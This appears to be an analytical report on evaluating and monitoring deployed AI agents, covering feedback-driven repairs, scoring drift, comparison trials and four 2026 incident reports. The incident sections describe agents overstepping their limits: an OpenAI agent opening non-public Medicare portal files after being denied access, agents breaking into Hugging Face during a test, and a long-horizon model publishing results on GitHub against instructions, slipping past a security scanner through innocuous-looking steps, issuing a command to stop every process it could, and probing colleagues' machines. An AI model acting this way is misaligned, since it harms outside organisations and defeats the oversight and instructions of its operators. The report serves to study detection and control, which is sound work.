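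### Repairs and scores in other deployments

Feedback can also direct effort to faults that cause few of the complaints. NVIDIA has an internal assistant that sends employees' questions to one of seven specialist components. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) analysed 495 "thumbs-down" ratings from the assistant's first three months. In 26 cases (5.25%), the assistant had chosen the wrong component, such as sending a question about vacation days in Canada to the component for public holidays. In about 3.2%, it had reworded the question incorrectly.

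NVIDIA's developers retrained the parts responsible. A model about a tenth the size of the old one chose the right component 96% of the time and cut the delay by 70%, a worthwhile improvement. Rewording improved by 3.7% on a test set built from the failed questions, but that is little evidence of whether employees became more satisfied. The two faults together caused fewer than one in ten of the complaints, so even perfect repairs would have left most of them.

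An organisation may also change how it scores its agent between measurements. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, studied a business-analysis agent that their own team operates. To save money, they first showed the evaluating model only the beginning and end of long reports, about 6% of the text. When they showed it the full text of the same 20 reports, the average score fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the share it judged free of contradictions fell from 90% to 5%. If they had released a new agent at the same time, it would have looked much worse than the old one even if its reports were just as good.

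Shah and colleagues avoided this by using the same scoring model for all seven versions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends regularly rescoring a fixed set of clinician-labelled cases, which can reveal a change in the scoring model. Clinicians also need to review fresh cases, because a model that still scores the old cases accurately may make mistakes on new kinds of patient.

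A quality gate's own results are weak evidence that it works. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), a gate approved 36 of 38 test runs over four weeks, and no approved build failed a later run. But the same gate evaluated the later runs, so it would probably have missed any fault it could not detect the first time. Repairs can also create new faults. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (2026) describes an ordering agent whose developers found that fixes to a check for the customer's confirmation had over-corrected.

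### Tracing corrections in X-ray experiments

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) studied who notices and corrects mistakes, which average scores do not show. The study covered three sessions at an X-ray facility, with more than 50 hours of active work. One scientist set the goals for mapping thin films of tiny crystals. A lead agent passed the work to four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement and plotted the results.

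The researchers kept all 4,794 messages. Language models labelled each message without seeing who had sent it, then extracted ideas, decisions, findings and corrections. For each correction, they looked for the message that introduced the error, the one that caught it and the one that reported a fix. A link counted only if at least two of three model checks confirmed it.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
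|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Involved two or more participants | 61% | 68% | 59% |
| Lead agent introduced the error | 61% | 45% | 45% |
| Scientist caught it | 20% | 9% | 18% |
| Lead agent caught it | 47% | 41% | 48% |
| A specialist agent caught it | 33% | 51% | 34% |

The scientist and the agents tended to catch different kinds of error. In the third session, the scientist asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then saw on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and a specialist agent corrected the code. The agents caught a tenfold error in a value the scientist gave them. Between 44% and 52% of decisions drew on another participant's idea or evidence.

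This gives a fuller picture of collaboration than a count of approvals, but it cannot provide a catch rate because the record includes only errors that somebody caught. The scientist's 9–20% is therefore a share of corrections, and there may be many errors that neither the scientist nor the agents caught.

A correction with several participants also does not necessarily mean that the team worked well. In the second session, which had the highest share of such corrections, the lead agent could hold less of the conversation in its working memory, and the other agents often corrected its statements about their own programs. Some of the teamwork therefore consisted of clearing up confusion within the team. Luthra and colleagues ran no sessions with the scientist alone or the agents alone, so they cannot show whether the combination produced better maps.

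The labels seem fairly reliable. Two OpenAI models checked the Anthropic model's labels and confirmed 84% and 79% of the correction histories. Among the histories both confirmed, the share with several participants was still 58–70%. But the study covers one scientist, one instrument and one agent system.

It also compares set-up times before and after. An experiment of this type used to take roughly six hours to set up, whereas the three sessions took between 100 and 133 minutes. The saving is probably real, but the six hours is a rough figure for earlier practice, not a timed baseline for the same experiments. Set-up times did not fall steadily over the sessions, partly because the third needed more complicated analysis. Luthra and colleagues estimate that a basic set-up would now take an hour, but they calculated this by adding the fastest times for each step from different sessions.

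### What a comparison group would add

A comparison group shows what would have happened without the change. Airbnb's developers had something close to this when they tested a system that suggests replies to customer-service staff, though the system is barely an agent because it only drafts text. Forty employees marked suggestions as good or bad during live work on more than 5,000 cases. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the original model with two retrained ones, one using these judgements and the other using labels that people had added to stored records.

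Helpfulness scores were 0.658 for the original model, 0.691 for the model with stored records and 0.713 for the model with live feedback. A simple before-and-after study would have made the whole gain of 0.055 look like an effect of live feedback, but the model with stored records achieved 0.033 of it, or 60%, without the live workflow. The remaining 40% may still overstate the effect of live feedback, because the test cases came from that feedback and could have favoured the model trained on it.

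The comparison also has to fit the question the study is meant to answer. T-Tech randomly assigned customer-support conversations to either its agent or its older scripted bot, with about 17,500 in each group. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the bot. Customers who dealt with the agent were also less likely to return within 48 hours (28.9% against 34.1%), which makes it less likely that the agent was simply closing unsolved cases. Reviewers found errors in 9.3% of the agent's conversations and 25.9% of the bot's.

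Both systems ran during the same eight days, so a quiet week or a change in customers' problems cannot explain the difference. The trial shows that the new agent beat the old bot, but not how much of the improvement came from the cycle of review and repair behind the new agent.

An earlier trial at T-Tech showed why a release gate needs results from actual use. One version of the agent more closely matched the answers that human operators would give, and won 74.2% of direct comparisons, excluding ties. With real customers, however, it closed 78.6% of conversations without an operator, while the other version closed 84.4%.

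Canvas Medical could isolate the effect of Hyperscribe's feedback cycle by giving every clinic the new foundation models and randomly choosing which clinics also receive the repairs prompted by feedback. Clinicians could then check a random sample of notes from both groups without knowing which version had produced each note. The difference between the groups' results would measure what the repairs added to the models. If every clinic eventually needed the repairs, the company could randomise the order in which clinics received them.

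Such a study would need many clinics, because notes from the same clinic tend to resemble one another. Ren and Ahn demonstrated the problem by randomly splitting their agent's 1,136 users 4,000 times into two groups that were treated the same. A test that counted every exchange as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits. When they accounted for the similarity between each user's exchanges and adjusted the thresholds, the figure fell to 4.5%. But the corrected test could reliably detect only rises in the failure rate of at least 3.2 percentage points, which would nearly double the existing rate of 3.6%.

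A smaller organisation can get a comparison group from a gradual release. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5–10% of traffic to a new version for 24–48 hours and going back to the old one if results get worse. If the shop chose the conversations at random, it could compare both versions over the same days. But with 1,000 conversations a day, a new version given 5% of them would handle only 100 in two days. Ruling out even a 1% rate of wrong refunds takes 299 conversations without one, so the shop would have to run both versions for much longer.

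## What incident reports show about detection and response

Even a long comparison of two versions may miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations. People mostly learn about such failures from incident reports, which each describe a single case. Four cases from 2026 show how long an agent's misbehaviour went unnoticed and what the organisations did once they knew. Two involved agents working inside Meta and OpenAI. In the other two, OpenAI agents in training or testing got into other organisations' systems. Because none of the agents was serving customers, the cases are better evidence about how organisations respond than about the dangers of commercial agents.

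### Two hours at Meta

In March 2026, a Meta employee asked for help with an engineering problem on an internal forum. A colleague used an AI agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer without permission, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent, ended up exposing user data*. The employee followed the advice, which made large amounts of user and company data visible to engineers who were not authorised to see it. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the exposure lasted about two hours. Meta classed it as "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale, and carried out a security review.

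The agent only sent a message, and a person made the change that exposed the data. A permission prompt before the agent posted would have let the colleague read the answer first, but advice that convinced one engineer might well have convinced another. An automatic warning about any change that opens data to more staff would probably have been more useful, and it would also catch bad advice from people.

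Meta told The Guardian (2026) that nobody had mishandled user data, and pointed out that a person could also have given bad advice. But whether agents make such exposures more likely depends on how often agents and colleagues each give bad advice, and a single case is not enough to estimate either rate.

The two hours include the time it took to end the exposure, so Meta may have noticed it much sooner. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites the case as a reason to monitor agents in real time, but does not say who caught the problem or how. The case is evidence that monitoring works if monitoring software detected the exposure, but not if an engineer happened to come across the data.

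### Twelve weeks in Australia

OpenAI discovered its agent's breach of an Australian government website only after a separate attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July 2026. It arose in a cybersecurity test, not in customer use, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face therefore noticed the attack within five days of its start, but tracing it to OpenAI's agents took up to nine days.

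OpenAI then searched the records of its agents' past activity for similar cases. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found an agent that had opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent had been researching public spending on medicine and got into the files after the portal denied it some information.

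The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, read parts of the portal's program files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

Emails and text messages that a minister later tabled in parliament give a precise timeline. They are stronger evidence than a company's later summary because officials wrote most of them during the events. The dates below are in Australian time and come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on these documents.

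| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and tell the national cyber security centre | 88 |
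| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

(In the United States it was still 18 June when the agent opened the files. Counting from that date to 10 September gives the interval of 84 days.)

Of the 83 days before OpenAI's email, 54 passed before the company detected the access and 29 passed after. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had since learned to tell people even when it had only partial information. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) also reports that he agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email.

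The Australian side was slow too. OpenAI wrote to a public mailbox for reporting security weaknesses. Staff checked it once a day, and the email waited almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for its delay but also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

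OpenAI found the access two months later only because it had kept traces of what its agents did. By October, it was spending more than $500,000 a day using AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and it had notified more than 100 organisations. A shop with one refund agent has far less to search, but it also depends on having stored the agent's traces.

### Faster notice and the missing duty to give it

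Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during testing, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports his claim that this let the company tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. That figure should be compared with 83 days if it is counted from the access, or with 29 days if it is counted from when OpenAI found out. In the second case, it doesn't measure how quickly the alarm works. Either would be a large improvement, but this is a single case that the company chose.

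Australian law set no deadline for OpenAI to disclose its agent's breach of a government website. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that the government will require companies to report immediately when their models "go rogue".

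The published text is weaker than that. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes it as saying the government should "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) adds that the recommendations do not create a duty or set a start date. The government plans to bring in legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting.

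A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If the law had required OpenAI to report within 72 hours of discovering the access, the email would have arrived by about day 57 instead of day 83. The first 54 days would not have changed, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. A strict deadline might even discourage some companies from looking. A proposal from the parliamentary inquiry could address this problem by placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, as Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) describes. These experts could speed up both detection and reporting, provided they had access to the traces and enough computing power to analyze them.

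The law would also need to name who receives a report. Services Australia took five days after the email to confirm the weakness. A short first notice to an office with staff on duty, followed by a fuller report, would allow reporting to begin before all the facts are known.

### How OpenAI brought a suspended model back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes lifecycle management in practice, from limited release through suspension and repair to return. The company had built a model that could work alone on a problem for very long periods. When it let some staff use the model under monitoring, it found behaviour that its pre-release tests had not covered.

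In one internal evaluation, the model tried to beat the record on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions ask entrants to submit results publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up when they met the restrictions, but this one spent an hour looking for a way past them and then submitted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but that could not make the results private again because other entrants had already seen them. Six later record-setting entries cite the submission.

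In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, but the model then got past the scanner through steps that each looked acceptable on their own. It described what it was doing in its comments to the user, so anyone reading the trace closely could have noticed.

OpenAI suspended the model's internal use and made four changes:

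- It built new tests from the failures.
- It trained the model to keep following instructions during long sessions.
- It gave users a better view of the model's actions.
- It added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, and can pause a session and alert the user.

OpenAI then restored limited internal access, so the model went through the kind of suspended state that Kang and Wang's registry lacks.

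The evidence for returning the model to use was limited. OpenAI replayed a "small set" of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the harmful actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. The company does not say how many situations it replayed, what share of harmful actions was caught before and after, or what result would have kept the model suspended. If the set had contained 20 serious actions and the safeguards had caught every one, their true miss rate for such actions could still have been as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

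The replay also used old failures, which had helped to shape the new safeguards. Like the escalation thresholds that Chatrath and colleagues tested, the monitor could do worse on new cases. OpenAI acknowledges that the model did not necessarily attempt the same harmful action in the replay, so some of the improvement could be chance.

The severity ratings are also open to question. In one miss, the model issued a command that would have tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI counts this as low severity. That may fairly describe the result, but the monitor let the command through, and a similar command might run next time. In another miss, without good reason, the model explored its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to enter some belonging to colleagues.

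OpenAI adds that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since the model's return. When it published this on 20 July, it did not yet know about the Medicare access, which was already a month old. This shows that OpenAI could miss a serious incident for weeks, so the absence of observed incidents is weak support for the decision. It does not mean that the restored model had done anything wrong.

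The replay did not measure how often the monitor pauses harmless work, and OpenAI does not report it. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has been adjusting it to interrupt less. The user decides whether a paused session continues, so frequent false alarms could lead to approval fatigue here too.

### Comparing the four cases

| Case | What the agent did | Who noticed | Time until someone noticed | Notice to others | What changed |
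|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, March | Posted advice that led an engineer to expose data | Meta | At most about two hours | Internal alert; Meta later confirmed the incident publicly | Security review |
| Medicare, June | Opened non-public files | OpenAI, in a search of old records | 54 days | Email to the agency after 83 days | Real-time monitoring of tests; plans for a reporting law |
| Hugging Face, July | Broke into the platform during a test | Hugging Face | At most five days | Public disclosure by 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | OpenAI searched its records for other cases |
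| Long-horizon model, before late July | Published results against instructions; got past a scanner | OpenAI, during monitored use | Not published | OpenAI's post of 20 July | Suspension, new tests and monitor, limited return |

Organisations detected problems fastest when they were monitoring their own systems as the problems happened. In the Medicare case, neither the agent's owner nor the portal's owner was monitoring closely enough, and the access went unnoticed until OpenAI had another reason to search. Monitoring by the owner matters more when an agent can reach outside systems, because the people who run those systems may never notice a problem.

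Checking in two stages can greatly reduce the computation needed for real-time monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen point to Anthropic, which cut the extra computation for one set of safety checks from 23% to about 1% by running a lightweight check on everything and a more intensive one only on what the first flagged.

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that restrictions work only against failures somebody has predicted, in reply to people who would rather restrict agents than monitor them. The cases partly support this argument, because OpenAI's long-horizon model got past restrictions that had stopped earlier models. But monitoring that detects a problem only after an agent has published something is too late to prevent the publication. A restriction that usually holds is therefore worth having for irreversible actions, even with a monitor as backup.

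### Why four cases cannot give a failure rate

These reports establish that certain failures occur outside ordinary tests, that organisations can take weeks to notice them, and that nothing obliged OpenAI to tell the Australian government sooner. They do not show how often agents fail. OpenAI's search covered billions of evaluation and training runs, and it had notified more than 100 organisations by October. The resulting ratio, less than one affected organisation per ten million runs, is a poor measure of how often agents fail because many of those runs may have had no access to outside systems, a single organisation could have suffered several incidents, and the search was still going on.

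Early counts of affected websites also change. In September, the Australian government named the Medicare portal and three other websites that OpenAI's agents might have contacted, and said contact with the other three appeared normal. By 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five government websites.

Comparing companies is no easier. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, and Infobae reports that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records. Anthropic's agents may have behaved better, had fewer chances to misbehave, or done things that the review missed. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to plant known incidents in both companies' records and measure what share each company's search finds.

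A related problem is that detection times exist only for incidents that somebody detected. Suppose the shop's refund agent makes ten serious mistakes in a year. Staff notice four of them after a day each, an audit finds a fifth after 60 days, and nobody finds the rest. The average delay for the five known mistakes is 12.8 days. Without the audit it would have been one day, so the shop's record would have looked better if it had searched less. A regulator that ranked companies by their reported delays would reward those that don't audit their agents' past actions.

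Incident reports are least informative about the harm that monitoring prevents. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a session, it is unclear whether the model would have done damage or finished the job harmlessly. OpenAI could find out by letting a random sample of paused sessions continue in an isolated copy of the system, where mistakes do no harm. It could do the same with sessions the monitor let through. OpenAI could then use the share of harmful endings in each group to estimate how much damage the monitor stops, how much it misses, and how much useful work it interrupts.
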